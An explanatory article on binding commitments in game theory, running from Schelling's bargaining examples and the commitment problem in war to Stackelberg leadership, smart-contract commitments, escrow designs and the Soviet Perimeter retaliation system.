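# Binding commitments and machine-enforced treaties: how they work and how they can outlast the wish to keep them

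## What a binding commitment is and why giving up options can help

A commitment device removes or penalises an agent's later options so that others can rely on what it will do. The most common example is a contract that a court will enforce, which matters because few lenders would deal with a borrower they could not sue. Other devices work without a court. For example, a general who burns the bridges behind his own troops makes retreat impossible, and the enemy can see this. Commitments range from one-sided pledges that nobody can withdraw to treaties between states, and in some recent proposals a program replaces the judge.

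Binding commitments are a topic in game theory, the study of situations in which the best choice for each party (each "player") depends on what the others choose. Someone who decides alone, and whose preferences stay the same, never loses by having an extra option, because they can leave it unused. With several players, an extra option can hurt the player who has it. The others act on what they expect that player to do, and if they expect the player to be tempted to use the option later, they may act in ways that leave the player worse off. Giving up the option where the others can see it can therefore help the player.

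The economist Thomas Schelling (1956) made the classic statement of this idea in *An Essay on Bargaining*, writing that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind ...". In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalled that he got the idea as a graduate student from reviews of the founding treatise of game theory rather than the treatise itself. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations before writing it up.

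Schelling's example of a house sale shows how this works. A house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer says he will pay no more than $16,000, but the seller doesn't believe him, because he would still gain by buying at $18,000. Suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. He would now lose money by buying at any higher price, so a seller who understands the bet can either take $16,000 or keep the house. However, the seller can pay the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. The third party has reason to accept, because the bet pays nothing if the sale goes through at $16,000. Schelling's solution was to bet with so many people that approaching them all would cost the seller too much.

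Schelling found the same tactic in ordinary politics. Union leaders who persuade their members that only an incompetent would settle for less than $2 can no longer accept $1.60, and management knows it. A government has a firm position for the same reason when it negotiates under a law that its legislature will not reconvene to change. Schelling conceded that an observer can seldom tell whether the tactic is deliberate or accidental, so these cases are better as illustrations of the logic than as evidence of how often people follow it.

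### Why some threats are empty

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) describes two countries that dispute a territory. Each can mobilise its army or refrain. In the simplified version here, which uses made-up numbers, country B moves first. If B refrains, the two negotiate a division. If B mobilises, country A must either fight or yield. The payoffs below are numbers for how much each country values each outcome.

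| What happens | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| B refrains | 3 | 3 |
| B mobilises, A yields | 1 | 4 |
| B mobilises, A fights | 0 | 0 |

Backward induction solves such a game by starting from the last decision. If B has mobilised, A gets 1 by yielding and 0 by fighting, so A yields. B can work this out beforehand, so it mobilises and gets 4 instead of 3.

If A announces that it will fight and B believes it, B refrains. Neither country then has reason to change its plan, because B would get 0 instead of 3 by mobilising and A never has to fight. This makes the pair of plans a Nash equilibrium, which Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling’s Strategy of Conflict*, defines as a prediction of a strategy for each player that maximises the player's own expected payoff, given what the theory predicts for the others. But A would not fight if B mobilised. In 1965 the economist Reinhard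 Selten proposed a stricter standard, the subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is a set of strategies in which nobody would gain by departing from the plan at any point in the game, even points never reached. A's threat fails this test, and the only pair of plans that passes is that B mobilises and A yields. Myerson traces this work back to Schelling, since Selten had remarked a year earlier that the game theory of the day assumed away the problem of commitment.

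Suppose next that A has a device that makes yielding impossible. B now gets 3 if it refrains and 0 if it mobilises, so it refrains. A gets 3 instead of 1, although its preferences are the same and it has one fewer option. Automatic nuclear retaliation rests on this reasoning. The device does not have to be certain to work because, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes, a modest risk of war can be enough to deter. If A will fight with probability *q*, B's expected payoff from mobilising is 4(1 − *q*), which is less than 3 when *q* exceeds one quarter.

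A threat is credible when others have good reason to expect its maker to carry it out, and a special device is only one way to give them that reason. The payoffs above leave out any later disputes A might have. An insurance company that faces thousands of future claims has reason to fight an expensive lawsuit over a small one, because giving way would invite more. Schelling observed that such a company's threat to sue is more effective than a private citizen's. The company's reputation makes its threat credible, as a burned bridge would, provided that the people it wants to influence can see both the pledge and the outcome.

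### Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma

If both countries must choose simultaneously, the same payoffs create a game called Chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B mobilises | B refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **A mobilises** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **A refrains** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

Each country wants to mobilise only if the other will not. There are two equilibria in which exactly one mobilises, and a third in which each mobilises with probability one half, so both do so a quarter of the time. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences concludes from the third equilibrium that making defeat less bad reduces the risk that both mobilise. If the loser's payoff rises from 1 to 2, each country mobilises with probability one third, and the chance that both do falls to one ninth.

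A visible and irrevocable move changes the outcome. An irrevocable commitment is one that its maker cannot withdraw or alter, even after coming to regret it. If A mobilises first and cannot reverse the order, B gets 0 by mobilising too and 1 by refraining. B therefore refrains, and A gets 4. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* explains the idea with the stock image of a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window. Schelling's example was a driver who speeds up until he cannot stop, which leaves the other driver as the only person still able to prevent a crash. Schelling called this the "last clear chance", a phrase he borrowed from accident law. If both drivers use the tactic, neither can prevent the crash.

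Changing only the loser's payoff turns Chicken into a different game. That payoff becomes −1 if the humiliation of facing a mobilised rival unprepared is worse than war.

| | B mobilises | B refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **A mobilises** | 0, 0 | 4, −1 |
| **A refrains** | −1, 4 | 3, 3 |

This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. A does better by mobilising whatever B does: it gets 0 rather than −1 if B mobilises, and 4 rather than 3 if B refrains. The same holds for B. So both mobilise and get 0, though each would get 3 if both refrained. Committing first no longer helps either side. If A commits to mobilising, B mobilises, as it would have done anyway, and if A commits to refraining, B still mobilises and A gets −1.

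Two arrangements do help. Both countries can bind themselves to refrain, as in a treaty that some authority will enforce. Or A can commit to refrain if B refrains and to mobilise if B mobilises, and let B go first. B then gets 3 by refraining and 0 by mobilising, so it refrains. Schelling reached the same result with a diagram. He found that if the players move in turn, only the second mover needs to be able to bind itself, but if they move simultaneously, both must be able to make enforceable promises. Later work loosens the requirement for simultaneous moves by letting each side's commitment depend on the other's, for instance through programs that read each other's code.

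### Threats, promises and the conditions they share

The two games call for different kinds of commitment. In the territorial game with turns, A has to bind itself to a punishment that it would rather not inflict. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, A would punish willingly, since 0 beats −1, but it needs a device to bind itself to forgo the 4 when it could take it. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, based his terms on this difference. He defined a threat as a commitment to do something that the person making it would clearly prefer not to do when the time came. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is only giving a warning, because he would want to call them anyway.

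A threat can deter even if carrying it out would hurt its maker more than its target, as long as the maker has no way out. In the territorial game, B's decision depends on B's own payoffs and on whether A will fight, so A's threat would still deter B if fighting hurt A ten times as much as it hurt B. Schelling rejected an earlier view, which he attributed to the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, that a threat is plausible only if it would hurt its target more than its maker. The comparison of harms matters more when mistakes can happen, because a player who may have to carry out the threat by accident has to consider how much that would hurt.

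A binding commitment can also make a promise believable. Schelling pointed to the textbook "right" of a corporation to be sued, which seems like a burden but gives the corporation the power to borrow and sign contracts. Without a similar power, a kidnapper who wants to free his prisoner and a prisoner who would gladly promise silence may find no way to make that promise binding. The person who receives a promise can normally waive it, whereas a threat is useless if its target can cancel it. A successful promise also has to be kept when its maker would gain by breaking it, while a successful threat never has to be carried out.

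Threats and promises are often used together. To get spies to turn themselves in, for example, a state must both threaten to hunt them relentlessly and promise immunity to those who come forward. A party makes a unilateral commitment without the consent of the others, and such a commitment can reassure as well as threaten. Schelling remarked that a country about to acquire an overwhelming surprise-attack weapon might have reason to renounce it unasked, if it could find a way, so that its rival would not strike first in desperation. A joint commitment binds several parties to one another, and they can normally undo it together.

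All of these work only if the act is fixed, the other side knows of it in time, and the other side can still respond. Vague terms leave the act unfixed. If they don't specify exactly which offence triggers the punishment, both parties will have an interest in deciding, when an offence occurs, that it doesn't count.

Schelling imagined a society in which saying "cross my heart" makes a promise absolutely binding. When a buyer and seller bargain face to face, the first to swear to a final price wins, because the other must accept it or lose the sale. When they bargain by post, each may commit to a different final price before the other's letter arrives. Neither can then back down, so no sale is possible at any price.

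The third condition fails when the target has already acted, or cannot control the people it represents. It can also fail by design, as in Schelling's example of a traffic officer who carries numbered tickets that nobody can erase and writes down the licence number before speaking to the driver. By then the driver cannot avoid the ticket by threatening the officer.

### The commitment problem between states

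Schelling noted that neither people nor nations have a simple, universal way to commit themselves. Among nations, this can lead to war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states that take the harm of war into account ever fight, when both could accept the expected result as a settlement and avoid that harm. One of his answers was that each side has private information about its own strength and resolve, and has reason to exaggerate or hide it. The other was the commitment problem, in which states can't reach a bargain they both prefer to war because at least one of them would have an incentive to break it.

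*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) models two states disputing a territory worth 1 in each period. War gives the whole territory to one of them permanently and destroys a share of its value. If state A would win with probability 0.3 and war destroys a fifth of the value, A can expect 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 per period from war, and B can expect 0.56. These add up to 0.8, less than the 1 available without war, so any division that gives A between 0.24 and 0.44 is better for both than fighting.

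Now suppose A is growing stronger and from the next period would win a war with probability 0.7. A permanent division that gave A 0.4 would still suit both better than war today. But once A is strong, it can expect 0.56 from war, so it will not accept 0.4. B foresees that it will have to concede 0.56 and keep 0.44. Even if A hands over the whole territory for the one period before the shift, B does better to fight at once, as long as it discounts each later period by less than about a fifth. A would gladly bind its future self but has no way to do so. Powell's general condition is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts, from one period to the next, by more than the surplus that peace would save.

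B attacks to avoid the worse peace terms it would face later, even if it expects no attack. It does so even though nobody is greedy, mistaken or misinformed. Fearon adds that B has a commitment problem too, since it would have no reason to fight now if it could make a believable pledge to fight later rather than accept worse terms.

Some of Fearon's historical cases fit the pattern more closely than others. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands to the Soviet Union, in part because the Finns did not trust Stalin to stop there once he held them. Before 1914 Austrian and German leaders feared a stronger Russia, and nobody could have enforced a Russian pledge of restraint in the Balkans. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way. Fearon thinks the fear made them more willing to risk war, but he does not claim that it caused the First World War by itself.

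Scholars disagree about how much of war the commitment problem explains and how much private information does. Powell argues that the commitment problem explains more in long wars, because after a few years of fighting both sides usually know each other's strength and yet keep fighting. He also treats a third explanation, that some prizes cannot be divided, as a commitment problem. Two states could settle an indivisible prize by a lottery with the same odds as the war and none of its destruction, but they do not, because the loser would have no reason to accept the result. Binding arbitration has the same weakness wherever the losing party can walk away.

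States have sometimes found partial substitutes for an enforcer. Fearon points out that a rising state may gain by giving away some of the sources of its new strength. He interprets the old European practice of territorial "compensation" this way: a power that had grown let its rivals grow too, which gave them less reason to attack. Like burning a bridge, this gives up options, here to reassure rivals. A more ambitious remedy would be to build the missing enforcer. "Treaty bot" is an informal name for a machine that the parties to an agreement build or accept to carry out and enforce its terms. Leskelä, who considers bargaining among advanced AI systems, expects that a greater ability to commit could help them avoid the failures of human diplomacy, but warns that it would also make their threats more effective.

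## What a party gains by committing first and irrevocably

In 1934 the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described a market in which one firm, the leader, fixes its output before its rival, the follower, chooses. Suppose two firms sell the same good and the profit on each unit, in dollars, is 12 minus the number of units they produce together. If they choose simultaneously, each produces 4 units and earns $16. If firm 1 commits first to some quantity *q*, firm 2 earns the most by producing (12 − *q*)/2 units. Firm 1 then earns *q*(12 − *q*)/2 dollars, which is highest when *q* is 6. Firm 2 produces 3 units, so firm 1 earns $18 and firm 2 earns $9.

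*Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (2025) explains that the leader gains because it takes the follower's reaction into account, while the follower has to treat the leader's output as fixed. This works only if the leader cannot change its output later. Once firm 2 has settled on 3 units, firm 1 could earn $20.25 by cutting its own output to 4.5 units. If firm 2 expected this cut, it would produce more than 3 units, and the leader's advantage would disappear.

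The follower can earn more than the leader. Suppose each firm sets a price instead and has no costs. Each sells 12 units, minus two for every dollar it charges, plus one for every dollar its rival charges. If they choose simultaneously, each charges $4 and earns $32. If firm 1 leads, it charges about $4.29 and earns $32.14, but firm 2 charges slightly less and earns $33.15. Von Stengel (2010), in *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games*, proved that in a broad class of symmetric two-firm markets, the follower always earns either more than the leader or less than it would under simultaneous choice.

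### Committing to a mixture of actions

A leader can sometimes gain more by committing to choose among actions with set probabilities than by committing to a single action. The game below is from *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016). The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Leader plays down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

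Up is better for the leader whatever the follower does, so in simultaneous play she plays up, he plays left, and each gets 1. If she commits to down, he plays right and she gets 2. She can also commit to a mixed strategy, in which a random device picks her action with fixed probabilities. If she plays up 49% of the time and down 51%, he expects 0.51 from right and 0.49 from left, so he plays right and she averages 2.49. As the odds approach even, her payoff approaches 2.5. The follower must know the odds but not see the result of the draw. If he saw the result, he would play left whenever it was up, and she could never average more than 2.

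Security agencies use this model to plan patrols. The defender commits to a random schedule, and an attacker who has watched the patrols picks the best target. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) lists systems built on the model for Los Angeles airport and the US Coast Guard.

*Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) gives the general result that, in a finite two-player game, a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. One reason is that she can commit to the mixture she would play in her favourite equilibrium, and the follower's equilibrium reply is still a best reply to it. He may have other best replies that are worse for her, but in almost all games she can adjust the probabilities in her mixture to get as close as she likes to the payoff she would have if he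 broke ties in her favour.

Committing first can hurt a leader who cannot randomize. In the game of matching pennies, the leader wins $1 if two coins show the same side and loses $1 if they don't. If she commits to heads, the follower shows tails and she loses. If she commits to choosing between heads and tails with even odds, she averages zero, the same as in equilibrium. Conitzer notes that in all such zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the best commitment is the strategy that secures the most against the worst reply. Commitment therefore gains the leader something only when the players' interests partly coincide. The result also depends on there being only two players, and von Stengel and Zamir found that most of their conclusions no longer hold with three or more.

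### Committing to a response rule

A leader can also commit to a rule under which her action depends on what the follower has done. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, country A did this when it bound itself to refrain if B refrained and to mobilise if B mobilised. Engineers who study the control of large systems call this a reverse Stackelberg game. Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn (2012), in *Reverse Stackelberg games, Part I*, name road tolls and electricity pricing as applications.

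In one numerical example, the leader picks a number *u*, the follower picks a number *v*, and each wants to minimize a cost. The leader's cost is (*v* − 5)² + *u*², so her ideal is *u* = 0 and *v* = 5. The follower's cost is *u*² + *v*² − *uv*, so his best reply to any fixed *u* is *u*/2. If she commits to 0, he picks 0 and her cost is 25. The best single number she can commit to is 2. He then picks 1, and her cost is 20 and his is 3.

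Suppose she commits instead to the rule *u* = 2*v* − 10. His cost is now lowest at *v* = 5, where it is 25. That choice makes *u* equal to 0, so she gets her ideal outcome at no cost. If he picked 1 as before, *u* would be −8, his cost would be 73 and hers would be 80, so the rule contains a threat in Schelling's sense.

The follower in this example cannot leave. Groot and colleagues note that in the economic theory of contracts the follower can usually decline to take part, but that their own formulation does not directly include this option. If he could leave at a cost of 10, this rule would fail, and the leader would have to offer him something better.

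### Contracts as cuts in the game tree

A rule like this depends on what the follower does, but a commitment can also depend on what he has committed to do, if the leader can read his commitment. Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that hold funds and release them by fixed rules. They make such commitments possible because anyone can inspect them and, once deployed, they run as written. *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) models games in which players can deploy these contracts before they play. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) calls a commitment absolute if it is irrevocable and can depend on the content of other parties' commitments.

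The model starts from a game tree, in which each branching point is a decision that belongs to one player. A contract matters to the other players only because of the moves it rules out, so Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach represent it as a "cut", in which its owner removes some of the branches at her own points. She must leave at least one way forward from every point that remains. If she won't know which of two points she has reached, she must cut both in the same way.

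Choosing a cut then becomes the opening move of a larger game, which backward induction can solve. If a second player chooses his cut after the first player, she can make hers depend on his. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach proved that a game with one contract has the same outcome as Stackelberg leadership, and that a two-player game with two contracts has the same outcome as a reverse Stackelberg game.

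Landis and Schwartzbach show the effect of a cut with a game in which player 2 has a coin and can give it to player 1 or keep it. If he keeps it, player 1 can accept this or trigger a nuclear war that destroys them both.

| What happens | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Player 2 gives up the coin | 1 | 0 |
| Player 2 keeps it, player 1 accepts | 0 | 1 |
| Player 2 keeps it, player 1 triggers war | −∞ | −∞ |

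As in the territorial game, player 1's threat is empty without a commitment, so player 2 keeps the coin. If player 1 can commit, she removes her option to accept. Player 2 then has to choose between a payoff of 0 and an infinite loss, so he gives her the coin. The threat would work equally well with any loss, however small.

In larger games it is harder to see what a leader can force, because the number of possible cuts grows exponentially with the size of the tree. For two players who can see every earlier move, Landis and Schwartzbach give a simplified version of an algorithm by Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach that avoids listing the cuts. Player 1 commits first and player 2 second. The algorithm works upwards from the ends of the tree and lists, at each point, the outcomes that player 1 can force:

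- At a point that belongs to player 1, the list contains everything she can force on either branch. It also contains any outcome further down that player 2 prefers to something on that list, because she can threaten him with the worse outcome unless he commits to the better one.
- At a point that belongs to player 2, an outcome on one branch stays on the list only if player 1 can force something on the other branch that is worse for him.

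In the coin game, player 2 decides whether to give up the coin or keep it, and if he keeps it, player 1 chooses peace or war. By committing first, player 1 can get him to give up the coin, because she can commit to war if he keeps it, and war is worse for him than the 0 he gets by giving it up. She can also get him to keep the coin in peace, since he would get only 0 by giving it up. She can't bring about war, because he would do better by giving up the coin. Player 1 prefers the first of the two outcomes she can bring about, so she commits to war if he keeps the coin, and he gives it up.

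### Games that commitments leave unchanged

Landis and Schwartzbach call a game Stackelberg resilient if its equilibrium payoffs stay the same when the players can make absolute commitments, in any order. The coin game is not resilient, even when only one player can commit. A game is resilient if its ordinary equilibrium is already every player's favourite outcome. They also proved that a game that is resilient when a given number of players can commit is also resilient when fewer can, so a designer needs to check only the case in which every player can commit.

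That check is easy for two players who can see each other's moves, because it only requires running the algorithm twice, once with each player committing first. With more than two players the problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method for it would also solve many other problems that have no known fast method. The proof turns a logical circuit into a game in which player 1 gains by committing exactly when some set of inputs makes the circuit's output true. If the number of players has no limit, the problem is PSPACE-hard, which computer scientists believe is harder still. These results concern the worst case, so a particular game may still be solvable by hand.

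Landis and Schwartzbach did this for two escrow designs, in which a contract holds a buyer's payment until a sale is complete. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari designed one of them for digital goods. The seller first publishes a hash of the item, a short fingerprint that the contract can later recompute, and both parties put down a deposit. If the buyer accepts the delivery, the seller gets the price and both parties get their deposits back. If the buyer disputes it, the contract checks the fingerprint, and the party in the wrong loses their deposit.

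Suppose the price is $10, each deposit is $3, and the item is worth $15 to the buyer. An honest sale leaves him $5 better off. But the seller can commit to sending a wrong item unless the buyer binds himself to dispute a correct one. If the buyer refuses, he receives a wrong item, disputes it and gets his money back, so he gains nothing. He therefore complies, because he then receives the right item and is still $2 better off after losing his deposit through the false dispute.

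The seller gets $10 either way. The attack therefore assumes that she is "weakly malicious", meaning she will hurt the buyer if it costs her nothing. It also requires that the buyer can commit. If only the seller could commit, he would accept a correct item once it arrived, and she could not make him dispute it. A deposit above $5 would defeat this version of the threat. But in the full design the seller can also submit meaningless data, and Landis and Schwartzbach found that she can then force the false dispute whatever the size of the deposit.

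Schwartzbach's own escrow design is resilient. It relies on an outside judge who settles contested disputes and is wrong less than half the time. The buyer must pay a deposit to raise a dispute, and the seller must pay one to contest it. Suppose the price and each deposit are $10 and the judge is wrong one time in ten. If the seller forced a false dispute and contested it, she would gain $10 nine times in ten and lose $10 otherwise, for an average gain of $8. An honest sale gives her $10, so she can no longer hurt the buyer without earning less herself.

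Her threat is also weaker. If she sends nothing and contests the buyer's complaint, he loses $20 only when the judge errs, or $2 on average. A false dispute would cost him $18 on average for an item worth $15, so he would rather refuse. The judge's fallibility helps here because the seller can't be sure of winning a dispute she provoked. This protection requires both parties to rely on a judge outside the contract.

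Landis and Schwartzbach suggest that contracts already running on major blockchains may be open to attacks of this kind. They base this on an analysis of designs and do not report an actual attack.

### Why the order of commitment matters

In the coin game, the order of commitment alone decides who gets the coin. Suppose player 2 commits first to keeping the coin, whatever player 1 commits to. If player 1 then committed to starting a war, she would only destroy them both, so she makes no threat and he keeps the coin. A follower who has already committed to ignoring threats is in effect the leader. But if both players commit without seeing each other's commitment, the result is war.

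Besides ignoring threats, a follower can commit to irrational replies that steer the leader towards the action the follower wants, as Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2025) note in *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*. Landis and Schwartzbach give an example based on the letters in which a new British prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike has destroyed the government. In it, spies report that the enemy will read the letters and has already given orders to strike if they call for retaliation. Ordering retaliation would now bring on the attack it was supposed to deter, while forbidding it would leave the country exposed. If the prime minister could commit first, Britain could make the same kind of demand of the enemy.

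With three players, one commitment can cancel another. In another example by Landis and Schwartzbach, player 1 moves first and chooses whether player 2 or player 3 moves next. That player then chooses left or right. The numbers below rank each player's outcomes, with 4 as the best.

| What happens | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 3 moves and goes left | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Player 3 moves and goes right | 1 | 1 | 3 |
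| Player 2 moves and goes left | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Player 2 moves and goes right | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Without commitments, player 1 hands the move to player 2, who goes left. Now suppose player 1 can commit first and player 2 second. Player 1 commits to handing the move to player 3 unless player 2 commits to going right. Player 3 would go right, which is the worst outcome for player 2, so player 2 commits to going right and player 1 gets her favourite outcome.

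Player 3 can prevent this if he is the first to commit. He commits to go left if player 1 makes that threat, so refusing would give player 2 his second-best outcome. Player 2 prefers that to giving in, so the threat no longer works. But if player 3 can commit only after the others, he can't prevent it. By then he knows whether he will have to move, and if he does, going right is better for him. Player 2 foresees this and gives in.

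### What the leader has to know and rely on

These results assume that the leader knows the follower's payoffs. If she has to learn them by watching how he responds, he has reason to mislead her. Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*. The follower chooses between a small sure payment and a gamble that pays him 1 if the leader plays her second action and nothing if she plays her first. The leader gets 1 if he gambles and she plays her first action, and nothing otherwise.

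If the sure payment is 0.1, she can play her first action 90% of the time and he will still gamble, so she averages 0.9 and he averages 0.1. But if he consistently behaves as if the sure payment were worth 0.99 to him, she will conclude that he gambles only when she plays her first action at most 1% of the time. She then averages 0.01 and he averages 0.99. Birmpas and colleagues showed that a follower can always compute an optimal or near-optimal deception, limited only by the payoff the leader can guarantee herself whatever he does.

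The leader also relies on the follower to respond to incentives, sometimes very small ones. Bulinski and colleagues proved that in almost all two-player games the best commitment is either a single action or a mixture that leaves the follower indifferent between replies, at least one of which would hurt the leader. In Conitzer's game the best mixture is even odds, and if the indifferent follower plays left, the leader gets 0.5 instead of 2.5. Moving back to 49% and 51% gives him a reason to play right, but he would lose only 0.02 by playing left, while she would lose 2. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) models followers who are more likely to choose an option the more it pays them but who sometimes choose a worse one. Even when such a follower seldom errs, the best commitment may differ greatly from the best one against a perfectly rational follower.

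Finally, the device has to do exactly what its owner intended. In the coin game, war means a loss of −∞, so even the smallest chance of an accidental war would make the threat a bad idea. If each player instead lost 100 in a war, a 1% chance of war would still cancel player 1's expected gain, because she gains only 1 when the threat works. Such a war could start because the device misfires or because player 2 keeps the coin by mistake.

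## Committed retaliation and its automation

Suppose a nuclear attack has destroyed most of a country, but its submarines can still destroy the attacker's cities. Retaliating would bring nobody back and would kill millions of people who had no say in the attack. A surviving leader who considered only the consequences might well not give the order. If the attacker foresees this, the threat to retaliate is empty, like country A's threat to fight over the territory, and the submarines don't deter the attack.

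One remedy is to take the decision away from the leader. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, the philosopher Kavka (1978) noted that strategists had considered giving it either to people with a strong and well-known wish to punish the attack or to machines that retaliate automatically.

### The doomsday machine and when a device is worth having

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the strategist Herman Kahn imagined the most extreme machine of this kind, a computer that would set off enough bombs to kill everyone on Earth if its sensors detected an attack on its owner. An enemy who knew about the machine would have every reason not to attack. Kahn opposed building it, objecting that a failure would kill too many people and leave nobody a chance to intervene.

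A simple test shows when a less drastic device would be worth having. Over some period, such as a year, let *a*₀ be the chance of an attack without the device and *a*₁ the chance with it. An attack causes the country a loss *L*. Retaliating adds a loss *R*, which could include fallout, another enemy strike and, if the country cares about them, the deaths of foreign civilians. The device also goes off by mistake with probability *f*, causing a loss *F*.

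Without the device, and with no retaliation, the expected loss is *a*₀*L*. With it, the expected loss is *a*₁(*L* + *R*) + *fF*. The country should therefore commit if

(*a*₀ − *a*₁)*L* > *a*₁*R* + *fF*.

The left side is the benefit of deterring attacks. The right side is the expected harm from retaliating when deterrence fails, plus the expected harm from false launches. In an invented example where the device cuts the chance of attack from 0.02 to 0.005, *L* is 100, *R* is 20 and *F* is 300, the benefit is 1.5. If the chance of a false launch is 0.001, the expected harm is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, so the device is worthwhile. If the chance is 0.005, the expected harm is 0.1 + 1.5 = 1.6, so it isn't. The two sides are equal when the chance of a false launch is about 1 in 214.

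The answer also depends on how well the country could deter its enemies without the device. If its ordinary forces already kept the chance of attack down to 0.006, the device's benefit would be only 0.1. The expected harm from retaliation would cancel this, so even a tiny chance of a false launch would make the device a bad idea. If the country put a much higher value on the lives that retaliation would end, with *R* at 300 instead of 20, the device would fail the test even if it never misfired.

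### Leaving the decision to chance or to a letter

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling described a threat that needs no such machine, which he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". A government can't convincingly threaten to choose a war that would destroy both sides. But it can put its forces on alert or send troops into a disputed area, which might start a war by accident or through a local commander's mistake. It is much easier to believe that a government would run this risk than that it would choose the war. As in the territorial game, even a modest risk of war can deter.

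In the test above, the possibility of losing control is a drawback, but here it deters the enemy. Unlike the owner of a doomsday machine, a government that uses this tactic can usually lower the risk again by standing its forces down. The philosopher David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, observed that a country may be able to deter without any settled intention to retaliate, because its enemy fears uncontrolled rage or can't tell what might happen.

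In the letters of last resort, the British prime minister passes the decision to submarine commanders. Landis and Schwartzbach treat such a letter as a self-executing strategy, but only by assuming that the commanders comply. A commander who opens an order to retaliate is in much the same position as the leader in the opening example, but also has a duty to obey, which may or may not be enough to ensure retaliation.

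The letters are secret, but everyone knows they exist, so an enemy has to guess what they contain. Suppose it would gain 1 from an attack that went unanswered and lose 99 if Britain retaliated. It would be deterred if it thought the chance of retaliation was above 1%. A prime minister could therefore forbid retaliation in her letter and still deter the enemy, as long as nobody leaked it. If the letter were published, she would have to order retaliation to get the same effect.

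### The Soviet Perimeter system

People often describe the Soviet system Perimeter, or the "Dead Hand", as a real doomsday machine. RAND, the American research organisation, describes it as an automated system that allows a launch without oversight or real-time commands from national leaders. Leskelä writes that the Soviet Union presumably built control systems that sensor input alone could trigger.

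Other popular accounts give people a larger role. According to HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*, the system checks for signs of a nuclear attack and then for a working link to the General Staff, the military high command. If the link works and 15 minutes to an hour pass without further signs of attack, the system shuts down. If the link is dead, the system gives launch authority to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, writes that three officers staff the bunker and that the sensors collect seismic, light and pressure data.

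Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025) gives the most careful account of Perimeter, though he warns that the record is fragmentary and rests mostly on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. In his reconstruction, Perimeter was a communication system within a larger launch procedure. Its "command missiles" could send the launch order directly to individual silos if an attack had cut the normal chain of command.

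In peacetime, Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. To change this, the country's leaders first had to send a "preliminary command". They would do so after a conference call that almost certainly required more people than the General Secretary alone. This command did not launch anything. It made a launch order physically possible, and it authorised at least one reserve command post to give that order if three things had happened:

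- The country's leaders had sent the preliminary command.
- The reserve post had confirmation of nuclear explosions.
- The reserve post had established that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were gone.

Nobody outside the system knows how much freedom the officers at the reserve post had once these conditions held. But Podvig cites Soviet documents showing that officials in the 1980s discussed a mode in which the post would send the launch order automatically. They would have switched it on in a period of high tension and told the adversary. The idea did not win enough support among the leaders, and the documents show that the system never operated this way. Someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation and decide.

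Smaller details in the popular accounts are also unreliable. Beudot writes that the command missiles rise 30 miles above the Earth, but Missilery.info, which describes the flight tests that began in December 1979, gives a peak altitude of about 4,000 kilometres.

The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, and a secret device can't deter an attack. In the test above, the chance of attack is then the same with or without the device, so the left side is zero. With the invented numbers and a false-launch chance of 0.001, the country gets no benefit and has an expected loss of 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on command systems and visited Perimeter's bunkers, later called the secrecy "utter stupidity", according to a column in West Hawaii Today (2012). The officials who proposed the automatic mode seem to have understood this, since they planned to announce its activation.

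An announcement might not have worked either. Podvig notes that the Soviet Union never tried to explain the basic principles of its launch procedures to the United States, and doubts that it would have succeeded. Its 1982 pledge not to use nuclear weapons first met considerable scepticism.

Perimeter may also have had a purpose that secrecy did not defeat. According to a *Wired* article quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, Yarynich and another interviewee, Zheleznyakov, thought the system was meant to restrain the Soviet side. A leader who fears that an attack will destroy his ability to respond has reason to launch as soon as an alarm sounds. If he knows that the country can retaliate even after his death, he can wait. Zheleznyakov said the point was "to cool down all these hotheads". This would make a mistaken launch less likely, and only the Soviet leaders needed to know about the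 system for it to work.

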